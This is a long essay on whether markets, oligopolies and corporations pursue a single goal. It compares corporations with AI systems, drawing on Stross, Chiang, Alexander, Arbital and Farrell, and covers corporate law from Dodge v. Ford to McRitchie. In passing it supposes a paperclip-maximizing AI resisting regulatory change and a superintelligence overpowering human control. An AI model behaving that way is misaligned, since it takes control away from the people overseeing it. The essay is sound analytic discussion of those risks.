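Whether an extra road speeds up or slows down traffic depends on how busy the roads are. In Braess's original example, translated into English in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), journeys at a traffic flow of 6 take 83 minutes without the extra road and 92 with it. At a flow of 2, everyone uses the extra road and it shortens journeys, while at a flow of 20 nobody uses it.

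It is unclear how often real roads behave like this. People have claimed several cases, including a temporary closure of 42nd Street in New York, but Wolitzky calls most of the evidence anecdotal. He also mentions a simulation in which closing Main Street speeds up traffic between Cambridge and Boston, but says one can debate how convincing such simulations are.

A more basic limit is that the drivers in the 1968 paper minimize a single quantity only because each delays the others as much as they delay him. A lorry delays a car more than a car delays a lorry. Braess and colleagues observe that once a model includes both, the equations no longer come from a minimization problem. Whether or not the traffic settles into a pattern, it may not minimize anything.

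### What two rival firms maximize

Economists have asked the same question about industries. *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) begins its summary with two easy cases. A monopolist maximizes its profit. In a competitive industry, every firm is selfish, but the market behaves as if some agent were maximizing social welfare. An oligopoly, an industry with only a few firms, lies in between. Slade derives the conditions under which its equilibrium is what a single imaginary agent would choose if it had a "fictitious" objective.

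In 1838, Augustin Cournot gave the example of two people who own neighbouring mineral springs. In this version, with illustrative figures, bottling costs nothing, and if the owners sell *Q* bottles a day between them, the price is 120 − *Q* cents. In equilibrium, each sells 40 bottles at 40 cents and earns $16. If each sold 30 bottles at 60 cents instead, each would earn $18. Because bottling costs nothing, the total gain to buyers and sellers would be greatest if the owners gave away 120 bottles.

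If the two owners sell equal amounts, these are the quantities to compare:

- joint profit is 120*Q* − *Q*², which is highest at 60 bottles;
- the potential is 120*Q* − ¾*Q*², which is highest at 80;
- the total gain to buyers and sellers is 120*Q* − ½*Q*², which is highest at 120.

With two identical springs, the potential is exactly halfway between profit and total gain. With *n* identical springs, profit makes up 1/*n* of the mixture, or a tenth if there are ten. As the number of springs grows, the mixture therefore moves from profit alone, as in Slade's monopoly, toward total gain, as in her competitive industry. It's hard to imagine anybody aiming to maximize this mixture, since each owner wants only his own profit. Monderer and Shapley, who studied the same kind of competition, asked what the firms were jointly trying to maximize and said that they had no answer.

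The imaginary agent is useful even when the firms share no aim. *The Fictitious Payoff Function* (Slade 1989) showed that, for certain games, an economist can solve one ordinary maximization problem instead of tracing how several rivals react to each other over time. Slade's later article adds that an equilibrium that does not maximize the function is generally unstable, so a small disturbance would push the firms away from it.

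### Whose welfare a competitive market maximizes

In a 1960 article, the economist Takashi Negishi showed that, under textbook assumptions, the outcome of a market maximizes "social welfare" in the sense of a weighted sum of everyone's utility, meaning their satisfaction on some numerical scale. A person's weight is 1 divided by the utility that an extra dollar would bring that person. The assumptions are that nobody can influence prices, that everything people care about has a market, and that nobody's consumption or production affects anyone else directly.

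Economists often assume that utility grows with the logarithm of what a person can spend, so that every doubling adds the same amount. An extra dollar then brings a person with $10 nine times as much utility as it brings a person with $90. The weights are proportional to wealth, so the richer person counts nine times as much, which cancels this difference.

Suppose that these two people are the only buyers of 100 loaves of bread at $1 each. The richer person buys 90 loaves and the other buys 10. To check that this split maximizes the weighted sum, let *z* be the number of loaves the richer person gets. The sum is 9 log *z* + log(100 − *z*), which is highest where 9/*z* = 1/(100 − *z*), so *z* = 90. With equal weights, the sum would be highest at 50 loaves each.

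The weights come from the distribution of wealth, and an inheritance or a tax would change them, so they don't show that the market cares more about the rich. Maximizing a weighted sum of this kind isn't much of an achievement either, since a 60–40 split of the bread also maximizes one, with weights of 6 and 4. Negishi's result shows that the market leaves no further exchange that would benefit both sides, but not that the split is fair or that anyone would have chosen it.

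### Traders who bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) tested how much traders have to understand for a market to reach such an outcome without anyone aiming at it. They replaced human traders with "zero intelligence" programs that chose their bids and asking prices at random, had no memory and learned nothing. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices until two of them agree.

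One group of programs traded under a budget constraint, so buyers could not bid more than the item was worth to them and sellers could not ask less than their cost. A second group could trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the total gain from all trades as a share of the largest possible gain. Across five markets, the constrained programs averaged nearly 99 per cent, about the same as human traders, while the unconstrained ones averaged under 80.

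Suppose that a buyer values an item at $100 and a seller can supply it for $60. Any price between the two creates a total gain of $40 and affects only how they split it, so the traders don't have to find a sensible price. Efficiency suffers when the wrong people trade. Add a buyer who values the item at $70 and a seller whose cost is $90. If the $70 buyer deals with the $60 seller and the $100 buyer with the $90 seller, the total gain is $20 instead of $40. But if the $100 buyer picks bids at random from $0 to $100, three in ten will be above $70, which is more than the other buyer can ever bid. The auction therefore favours the $100 buyer, even though no program works out which buyer values the item more.

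Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. In *Double Auction Dynamics* (2003), they applied the same idea to price limits that should have no effect, such as a ceiling above the price at which supply equals demand. Such limits do change the results in laboratory markets with people, and a model with random traders reproduced many of these effects, though not all. A rule can therefore change an outcome even if nobody at the auction understands how.

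The computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten challenged another of the 1993 findings, that prices approach equilibrium, the level at which supply equals demand. In a 1997 report, "Zero is Not Enough", they calculated the average price that random bidding should produce. It is close to equilibrium when the supply and demand curves mirror each other, as they roughly did in some of the original markets, but can be far off when they don't. Cliff and Bruten then gave their traders a simple rule for raising or lowering their profit margins after seeing what others did, and prices came much closer to equilibrium. Their criticism doesn't undermine the finding of high efficiency, because the right buyer and seller can still trade with each other at a price far from equilibrium.

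Other economists doubt that the market imposes the budget constraint. An auctioneer doesn't normally know what a painting is worth to a bidder and can't stop her from paying more than that. If she holds back, it's because she doesn't want to lose money, so the constraint built at least one sensible rule into the programs. This view seems right, and it means the experiments show that traders in a well-designed auction need little good sense, not that they need none.

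### When the market has no consistent aim

High efficiency also doesn't measure effects on people outside the auction. LiCalzi (2011) relates the work on random traders to a general result about economies without externalities. If people in such an economy accept only trades that do not harm them and can go on trading, the economy must reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Suppose instead that each trade in the auction produced a $40 gain for the traders and $50 worth of smoke damage for the neighbours. The auction could be 100 per cent efficient by Gode and Sunder's measure, but each trade would leave traders and neighbours together $10 worse off.

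A second limit applies even without pollution. Even if everyone in a market has consistent preferences, their combined purchases can switch from one basket of goods to another while both are still affordable, which would not happen with a single consistent person.

Imagine one grower with 90 apples and another with 90 pears. The apple grower likes to eat four apples with every pear, and the pear grower four pears with every apple. If both fruits cost $1, the apple grower can afford 72 apples and 18 pears, and the pear grower 18 apples and 72 pears. Together they want 90 of each. If the price of apples doubles, the apple grower becomes richer and wants 80 apples and 20 pears, while the pear grower can afford only 15 apples and 60 pears. Together they now want 95 apples and 80 pears, so demand for apples has risen with their price.

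| | Apples wanted | Pears wanted | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 90 | 90 | $180 | $270 |
| New prices | 95 | 80 | $175 | $270 |

A single shopper who made these choices would be inconsistent. At the old prices, the shopper could have bought the second basket and kept $5, but took the first. At the new prices, both baskets cost the same, and the shopper took the second. Each grower was consistent, but the price change moved wealth from one to the other, and they spend it differently.

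In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the rationality of individual consumers places few restrictions on a market's excess demand, which is the amount of each good people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell at given prices. If all consumers are rational, excess demand changes without jumps as prices change, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero across all goods. Apart from some technical conditions at prices near zero, rationality guarantees almost nothing else. Any pattern of excess demand that meets these conditions could come from some group of rational consumers, provided there are at least as many consumers as goods. The economy may therefore have several equilibria, and prices need not move towards any of them.

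The theorem shows what could happen if tastes and possessions were chosen to produce a particular pattern of demand. Demand in real economies may be more regular. If everyone spent an extra dollar in the same way, for instance, moving wealth around would not affect total demand. But a claim about what "the market" prefers needs evidence that such a condition holds, and it isn't enough to show that individual buyers know what they want.

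Many economic models replace millions of people with one typical consumer. In "Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?" (1992), the economist Alan Kirman argues that such a model can fail even when the typical consumer's choices match those of the whole population. A policy change may alter the population's behaviour in ways the model doesn't predict. The typical consumer may even prefer one situation to another when every actual person prefers the reverse.

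### What a $300 charge does to the "goal"

Suppose all thousand owners on the lake have disconnected their filters, and the government starts charging every unfiltered farm $300 a month. Disconnecting a filter used to gain its owner $299, but now it costs him $1. The potential changes from 299*u* to −*u*, which is highest when no farm pollutes. Each owner gains only $1 by reconnecting his own filter, but once everyone has done so, each farm earns $700 again instead of nothing. The regulator's penalty in the AI race works the same way. With 3 points off for rushing, the potential is 0 when both developers test, −1 when one rushes and −3 when both do.

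A paperclip maximizer would resist a change like this, but the lake has nothing that could resist it. The owners kept the old potential high only because polluting was profitable, and when it stops being profitable, they raise the new potential just as reliably. Someone who believed that the lake "wanted" pollution might waste effort preparing for resistance from the system itself.

Some people, however, have good reason to oppose the charge. An owner near the outlet, whom other farms' waste never reached, may have been earning about $1,000 a month all along, and the charge costs him roughly $300 of that. Drivers' interests differ in the same way, and New Jersey sued to stop Manhattan's congestion charge before it began in January 2025. Even owners who want the charge would like to be exempt from it. An owner with the only exemption could disconnect his filter and earn $999 a month, so it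 would be worth spending up to $299 a month to lobby for it. If every owner lobbied successfully, the lake would fill with waste again.

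## Are corporations slow artificial intelligences?

Unlike the lake, a corporation can resist a charge that threatens its profits, for instance by hiring lobbyists. That makes a corporation easier to compare with an AI than a market is. The science fiction writer Charles Stross popularized the comparison in 2017, but writers had been describing organizations as artificial people for centuries.

### Artificial people and machines made of people

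Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) describes the state as "an artificial man", bigger and stronger than a natural one. Hobbes sees no reason to deny that a clockwork engine has an artificial life if springs and wheels can move it as muscles move a limb. In the artificial man, magistrates are the joints, reward and punishment are the nerves, advisers are the memory, and the laws are a kind of reason and will. People build the state for their own protection, so it has a purpose that its makers chose. Hobbes had a lower opinion of corporations, which he later compares to worms in the entrails of a natural man.

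In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, argued that an organization that uses people as cogs and levers is a machine, even though its parts are flesh and blood. His examples included armies, government bureaus and corporations. He warned that people who hand their decisions over to such a machine will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions. The programmers of the paperclip maximizer make much the same mistake when they give it the wrong goal.

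Phil Goetz applied the idea to AI risk in *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong. "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", one whose goals conflict with human values. Goetz imagines an AI that uses people as components, then says that corporations fit this description and that his readers probably already belong to one.

Goetz's argument concerns Joe, an Apple employee who wants more money for himself. If Joe could make Apple serve his own goals, it would give the money to him, but Apple tries to make money for Apple. Goetz infers that the company has acquired the same kind of goal as Joe, with itself as the beneficiary, and that Joe didn't consciously give it that goal. A commenter replied that making money for Apple is a roundabout way of making money for its shareholders. That is a simpler explanation, at least where the shareholders want the profit and can replace directors who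 fail to deliver it. Joe's case doesn't settle whether a group could have a goal that none of its members has.

Other commenters asked why Goetz had singled out corporations when governments and religions are also large organizations with aims. One cited ancient Egypt, which spent enormous wealth on tombs, and wondered whether "UFAI" would still mean anything if it applied to every human group.

### Stross uses companies as a guide to AI

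Stross first described corporations as aliens. *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (2010) summarizes a blog post in which he called them "non-human entities with non-human goals" and concluded that people are living in the aftermath of an invasion. In *Dude, you broke the future!* (2017), a lecture to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he instead called corporations "very old, very slow AIs".

In the 1790s, Stewart Kyd defined a corporation as a collection of individuals united into one body "under an artificial form". The body outlives its members, and the law lets it act in several respects as an individual. It can own property, take on obligations, sue and be sued. From 1844, anyone in Britain could create such a body by paying to register a company.

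But a legal person need not have any aims. A dormant company with no staff and no money can still meet Kyd's definition. Better evidence for Stross's view is that active companies pursue goals and replace employees much as a body replaces cells. Even the person at the top is dispensable. Stross mentions the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose own company had dismissed him two months before the lecture.

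Companies have different overt goals, such as making cars or selling life insurance, but Stross argues that all of them need revenue, because without it they go bankrupt or a bigger company buys them. He cites Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence and compares making money to breathing. But he also calls revenue the "implicit paperclip-maximizer goal" that companies share, which confuses a means with an end. Bostrom's machine makes paperclips for their own sake, whereas a mammal breathes so that it can do everything else. Stross then says that companies have "multiple agendas", including expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. His lecture offers little evidence about how single-mindedly they pursue profit.

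He says companies shape the law by lobbying and, where they can get away with it, by bribery. Regulators often come from the industries they regulate, because few other people understand those industries. The law is also slow. Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service, and by then it had spread around the world by subsidizing its drivers to undercut competitors.

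Some of Stross's examples can be explained without a slow AI. In the 1960s, the British transport minister Ernest Marples oversaw the closure of many railway branch lines. Stross recounts that Marples was making a fortune at the time from shares in a company that built motorways. His financial interest in road building is a sufficient explanation, and describing him as the instrument of a machine makes that motive harder to see.

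Stross also extends the comparison from single companies to groups of industries. Car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together form what he calls a paperclip-maximizing "ecosystem", which kills about one and a quarter million people a year on the roads. No board governs this ecosystem, so while a car company can decide to fit seat belts, the whole network of industries and governments can decide something only if its members agree. Some members evidently did act, since Stross credits regulation with making modern cars far safer than those of the 1930s.

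He does not expect anything like a human mind in a computer soon, and he dismisses predictions of runaway superintelligence as a religious story in technical language. He does not base these views on the likeness between companies and AI, but he does use the history of companies to forecast what people will do with AI. Websites funded by advertising need to hold people's attention, so he expects their owners to use machine learning to make apps more addictive. He also foresees convincing fake videos and propaganda aimed at individual voters.

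This method works best when companies like those in his history build the AI, because the same incentives then apply. It works less well for his final example, an app that rewards its users for attacking people from a hated group. Stross calls its developer "just a paperclip maximizer", but a reader of the published lecture pointed out that the developers would still have to be Nazis. Somebody would have to want the violence, even if advertising technology made such an app easier to build.

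### Chiang thinks Silicon Valley is afraid of itself

Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, published an essay on the same theme in the same month, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). Stross says he came across it halfway through writing his lecture. Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the earth with strawberry fields. He thinks technologists find this plausible because they already know organizations that behave this way. In his view, the strawberry picker does what every technology startup would like to do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

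Chiang thinks the machine lacks insight, the ability to recognize patterns in one's own behaviour. He used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems no human can but never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he noticed that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and leads them to let the market determine what is good.

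Chiang worries less about Google's AI research than about how hard it is to run an online business without Google. He also asks why Facebook has no paid version without advertising, and answers that Facebook doesn't want one. Its parent company did begin selling one in Europe in 2023, after disputes with regulators over its use of personal data. This fits Chiang's view that companies without insight need government oversight.

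Boing Boing (2017) reported Stross's lecture as if he and Chiang were both arguing that technology tycoons project their fears about their own businesses onto computers. Their arguments partly overlap, since Stross thinks Musk has failed to notice that he runs several slow AIs himself. But Stross uses companies as evidence of the effects AI will have, while Chiang treats the fear of AI as evidence about the people who feel it. Chiang grants that the fear is probably genuine, but says this does not mean it reflects a real threat.

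### Can a likeness make AI less dangerous?

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander accepts Chiang's comparison of corporations to AI but rejects the conclusion Chiang draws from it. He writes that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody would infer that stars are the real fusion plants and engineers will never build any others. If anything, the comparison counts against Chiang, because if companies harm people by optimizing for something too narrow, a far more capable optimizer with a narrow goal could presumably do more harm.

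Alexander, a psychiatrist, also distrusts the claim that technologists are projecting. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must hate them herself, and are shocked to learn that he is abusing them. Musk's fear could be correct even if it did come from his experience of business. Alexander adds that the idea started with Bostrom, at Oxford, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley became interested later.

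He thinks that Chiang offers no direct argument about AI, but the essay contains at least two. One suggests that a truly intelligent machine would have the insight to see that covering the planet in strawberries was a mistake. But insight changes behaviour only if someone also has a reason to use it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the machine could fully understand that people object and carry on regardless. Chiang's own description of companies supports this, because their managers have insight and the companies still don't act on it.

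The other argument is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. A commenter on Alexander's post replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be strange to assume most of them were safe to live with.

Several commenters thought Alexander had mistaken the subject of Chiang's essay. One, writing as komponisto, read the essay as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, which would not make it an argument that AI is safe. Another pointed out that the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI put money first, so reforming them would be one way to make AI safer.

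Chiang's later remarks support this reading. Klein (2023), in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, quotes him as saying that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. Klein adds that there is also plenty to fear when governments control technology. The reading also fits the end of Chiang's essay, where he asks companies to behave better than the AIs they fear. But the commenters' reading leaves out Chiang's claim that the fear of superintelligence need not reflect a real threat. He supports that claim mainly by describing the people who are afraid, so Alexander's objection to it stands.

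### A company can build an airliner, but can it win at Go?

The likeness is easier to judge one property at a time. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, compares the two this way at length. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, discusses many of the same properties and sets aside the fact that companies themselves use AI.

In some kinds of work, a company is far more capable than any of its employees. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's best. One group can work on the wings while others work on the engines and the electronics, so a large staff can apply more knowledge than any one person has. Miles notes that this gives a company a broader range of abilities than a person has, but not greater ability in any one field.

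Go, a board game of strategy, is different. Arbital imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when the best human players were still better than any computer. The company could pick its strongest player, but a thousand weaker colleagues would add very little, and it would probably lose to the world champion. In 1999, chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

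Business strategy seems closer to Go than to aircraft design, because a strategy has to hold together as a whole and planners can't simply divide it up. Arbital concludes that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, which by definition would not be true of a superintelligence.

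A company can at least ask everyone for a plan and choose the best. Miles uses a toy model to estimate how much this helps. In a version with illustrative numbers, ideas average 100 in quality, and about two-thirds fall between 90 and 110. If everyone thinks independently, the best of 10 ideas averages about 115, the best of 100 about 125 and the best of 1,000 about 132. Going from 100 people to 1,000 therefore adds about 7 points, compared with about 10 for going from 10 to 100, even though it requires ten times as many new hires.

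As Miles says, even this is too optimistic, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognize the best one. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that an expert commentator at first took for a mistake. A company committee playing Go would probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

### Why companies are slow

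Adding staff makes a company faster only when the staff can divide the work. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each. They can't share out a simulation, because whoever works on the hundredth simulated second needs the result of the ninety-ninth. Miles compares a company to a hard disk in the post, which can deliver an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive. A company's slowness is a large part of what makes it controllable, because it sometimes gives even governments time to react.

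A paperclip maximizer could also improve how it thinks. A company's thinking happens in its employees' brains, which it cannot redesign. It can change how they work together, but Arbital sees little interest in doing so. For example, few companies have tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. This may be because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

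That may underrate what companies have learned. A commenter on Goetz's post suggested that a present-day company sent back to the 1950s would soon outcompete its rivals, even with 1950s technology, because its management methods would be better. Others replied that improvement over decades is nothing like the rapid self-improvement people fear from AI. Both points seem right. Companies have improved how they organize work, but slowly enough for rivals to copy them and for legislators to respond.

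Corporations grow slowly for similar reasons. To add a hundred engineers, a company has to find, pay and train them, and they have ambitions of their own. A digital maximizer with enough computing power could start a hundred more copies of itself, which, according to Arbital, would cooperate perfectly.

### Employees who would refuse

Even a ruthless company consists of people who want things besides its success. Arbital gives the example of tobacco companies, which have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders but whose staff might still balk at turning themselves into paperclips. A board might conceivably end up doing something that would destroy everyone, including its own members, but companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once.

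The law also punishes individuals. If a company would gain from the murder of a rival's chief executive, the employees who arranged it would risk prison, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Managers also turn down profitable plans for other reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit or of what their friends would think.

This restraint is strongest when a plan would hurt the people who have to carry it out. It offers much less protection to customers and strangers, as the history of tobacco shows. People who would never agree to their own destruction may keep selling a harmful product for years, especially if each handles only a small part of the business.

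A company also has to deal with people in other companies, in government and among the public, who are as clever as its own staff and think at the same speed. The paperclip maximizer in Arbital's comparison might think so much faster than everyone else that it could ignore them. Together, these differences make a company a poor model of a superintelligence, and we can't infer from a company's record that a machine without the same limits would be safe.

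### What if the employees were AI systems?

Many of these limits come from the company's human staff. If fast, easily copied AI systems did the work instead, some of the limits would weaken and others would remain.

Faster workers could shorten a project far more than extra workers could. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 90 days of the work can be divided while the other 10 must be done in order. With 90 people it takes 11 days, and adding more people can't bring it below 10. With 90 AI workers who each think ten times as fast, it takes 1.1 days. But if 5 of the 10 days are spent waiting for a laboratory test, faster thinking can't shorten the wait, and the project takes 5.6 days. Waiting for factories, courts and customers would slow the company in the same way.

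Copying would remove most of the delay in hiring and training, though a thousand copies would be less useful than a thousand different colleagues. Suppose that in the toy model, nine-tenths of the variation in idea quality comes from something all the copies share, such as a blind spot or a lucky hunch. The best of 1,000 ideas then averages only about 110, less than the best from ten independent people. A company could get more variety by using several different models.

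Copies would not always cooperate, either. Two copies of one model would be on opposite sides if a buyer and a seller each used one to negotiate a price. Within a single company, copies with the same instructions might still work against each other if each saw only part of the situation. But they would have no careers or families to distract them, which removes one common source of conflict among human employees.

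Self-improvement would also become easier. A company can't rewire its engineers' brains, but it could retrain the models that do its engineering, or have those models help design their successors. It would still need chips, data and experiments, and someone would have to check that each change was an improvement.

A company would need a better strategist to get better strategy, since adding more mediocre ones helps very little. A company can already play Go at a superhuman level by running a program. If AI systems became equally good at business strategy, a company could follow plans that none of its human managers would have thought of, provided the managers were willing to approve plans they didn't fully understand.

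The most worrying change might be the loss of employees who refuse illegal orders. AI workers do not fear prison, and if they all run on the same model, they may all follow an order that some human employees would have reported to the police. But if the developer had trained that model to refuse such orders, a manager could not find a less scrupulous copy. The developer's choices would therefore matter more than any one employee's conscience does now. The directors and shareholders would still be human, and the law could still punish them.

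Competition would remain as long as several companies had access to similar AI. One company with fast AI staff among slower rivals might gain a lead that no human company could, but if they all had such staff, none would be faster than the others. Governments that still worked at human speed would fall behind all of them. Comparisons with a single machine cannot explain how an economy of such companies might go wrong.

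### Large models as markets and bureaucracies

The comparison can also run in the other direction. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) treat the large models behind chatbots and image generators as something like a market or a bureaucracy. They argue that it is a fundamental mistake to see these models primarily as intelligent agents.

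The argument builds on Hayek's account of prices, which summarize scattered facts but leave out most of the detail. Government statistics summarize a population in a similar way. Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model does the same for human culture, by learning patterns in a vast collection of text and images and using them to produce new text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

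In this picture, the danger comes from what the summary leaves out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Large models might fail similarly, because they tend to be least accurate about things that were rare in their training data. The comparison also suggests remedies. Societies developed libel law and peer review to deal with the effects of print, and deposit insurance to deal with those of banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to fight for such institutions.

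In the blog post *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong combines this view with Stross's phrase. He uses "slow-AI" for markets, bureaucracies, democracies, corporations, professions and ideologies. These all help people coordinate, but the label hides the fact that an organization can adopt a plan, while a market or an ideology can't.

Even if a large model resembles a bureaucracy, that isn't enough to show that AI shouldn't be seen as an agent. A bureaucracy is a social technology, but it can also have officials who set a target, check whether they are meeting it and change their methods if they aren't. A large model could likewise be part of something that acts like an agent.

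Farrell and colleagues describe current large models as no more agents than library card catalogues were. In their view, these models, unlike humans and other animals, cannot act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models in the light of evidence or come up with new goals. They recognize that future systems might be more like agents.

That description is harder to defend for the AI agents of 2026 than it was for chatbots that only answered questions. Developers build an agent by running a large model in a loop. A program gives the model a task and access to tools such as a web browser, then shows it the result of each action and prompts it for the next one. If the task is to repair some software, the agent can run the software, read the error message, try a repair and try another if the first fails. Like the mouse on the ice, it changes course when the results show that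 its actions have different effects. Even if the model itself is frozen, the growing record of the task allows the whole system to adapt, which a card catalogue can't do.

Developers now reward models for results, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests, as well as for text that people rate highly. The view that large models are summaries of human writing explains where most of their knowledge comes from, but it explains less about behaviour they learned by trial and error.

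Henry Farrell and his co-authors have kept to their view as the models have changed. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes an August 2025 post in which Farrell conceded that the models had improved on various measures, but noted that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had toned down his talk of human-level AI. Altman's choice of words is weak evidence about the systems. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, May 2026) still calls it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

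The word "self-motivated" makes the claim easier to defend, since today's agents generally start work because a person or another program has given them a task. But something can be an agent without choosing its own goals. A contractor who builds a house to somebody else's plans still chooses actions for their effects, and can do damage by choosing badly or reading the plans too literally. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is still useful for asking whose knowledge the models contain and who profits from it, but much less useful for predicting what an AI agent will do when its first attempt at a task fails.

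## Do companies pursue profit as a paperclip maximizer pursues paperclips?

People who compare companies to a paperclip maximizer usually assume that a company has one simple goal, profit or the value of its shares, and sacrifices everything else to it. This is a much stronger claim than saying that companies like making money. Bostrom's machine takes every step that would bring more paperclips and never gives up paperclips for any other purpose. A company like that would never knowingly turn down a profit and would rarely overlook one. Arbital gives two reasons to doubt that real companies come close. Executives can be lazy even when rivals threaten them, and employees won't go to any lengths to save the firm.

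Still, a company might behave this way whatever its staff would prefer, because the law might oblige directors to maximize profit or competition might ruin every firm that doesn't.

### What directors owe their shareholders

The most famous statement of the legal duty comes from a lawsuit against the Ford Motor Company. In 1916, the company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could sell every car it made. Henry Ford nevertheless planned to cut the price from $440 to $360, giving up at least $48 million in a year, and to pay no special dividends for the time being. He said he wanted to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares and had started a rival car company, sued.

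In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Ostrander, 1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors can choose how to pursue profit, but they can't replace it with another goal. The court made Ford's company pay a special dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford from expanding his factories, because "judges are not business experts" and the larger business might pay off in the long run. It also left wages and prices to the directors, so Ford could go on selling cars for $80 less than buyers would have paid.

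Ford's motives may have been less charitable than his testimony suggested. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its new River Rouge factory. Withholding dividends also kept money from two competitors. Ford would probably have had a stronger case if he had talked about business instead of philanthropy.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the case matters. Lynn Stout attacked it as a guide to corporate purpose in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford*, and Stephen Bainbridge defended it in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022). Delaware law matters more today because most large American companies are incorporated there. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, argues that Delaware courts settled the question of corporate purpose long ago in favour of stockholders.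 Lipshaw (2021) considers the maxim that corporations exist to maximize shareholder wealth "not so much right or wrong as meaningless". Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith and have no conflict of interest. Lipshaw thinks this protects almost any use of spare money that directors can connect to the good of the business.

Miller and Lipshaw could both be largely right, because Miller describes what directors should aim at and Lipshaw describes what a court will make them do. If courts accept almost any explanation, the duty can't hold a company to a single goal, though it may still influence directors who take it seriously.

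Directors can lose in court if they openly reject the goal of profit. The classified-ads website craigslist charged only for job ads in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. eBay bought 28.4 per cent of its shares in 2004 and launched a competing site three years later. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who owned the rest, responded by adopting a "poison pill", a plan that in effect prevented eBay from selling its shares as one block. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

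The Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the plan in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010). It held that the directors of a for-profit company could not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected maximizing shareholders' wealth. But it did not order craigslist to charge for more of its ads. Chandler wrote that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected, nobody could have objected. He added that under the business judgment rule, courts don't question a rational judgment that higher wages or a gift to charity will eventually benefit shareholders.

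Chandler also found it mysterious that craigslist led its market without trying hard to maximize profit. Buckmaster attributed the company's success to its public-service mission. If he was right, free ads may have helped the business as well as the public, and an outsider could not tell from the ads alone which the owners cared about.

### Owners who want something else

The US Supreme Court (2014) considered the goals of companies in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*. The families who owned three companies objected on religious grounds to providing health insurance that covered certain contraceptives. Some lower-court judges had reasoned that a for-profit company couldn't exercise religion because it existed to make money. The majority replied that modern corporate law does not require companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else". For example, if its owners agree, a company may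 spend more on pollution control than the law requires, or treat its workers abroad better than local rules require.

The case was about religious freedom, so the court did not decide in this passage what directors owe shareholders who disagree with them. The passage is compatible with the craigslist ruling, where one of the three owners did object. In both cases, the owners' wishes mattered more than any goal built into the corporate form.

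Founders can also write a second goal into the company's charter. The Supreme Court noted that over half the states already recognized the "benefit corporation", which seeks a public benefit as well as a profit. In Virginia, for instance, one of such a company's purposes must be to create a general public benefit.

One recent Delaware ruling makes companies look more like paperclip maximizers. Many investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so they can lose money when one of these companies profits by damaging the others. If a fund owns 1 per cent of every company, and one of them makes $100 million from something that costs the rest $150 million, the fund gains $1 million and loses $1.5 million. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in which the court held that directors have no duty to spare diversified shareholders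 such losses. "Shareholder value" in this sense is a narrow measure that can rise while the shareholders get poorer.

### Firms that never meant to maximize

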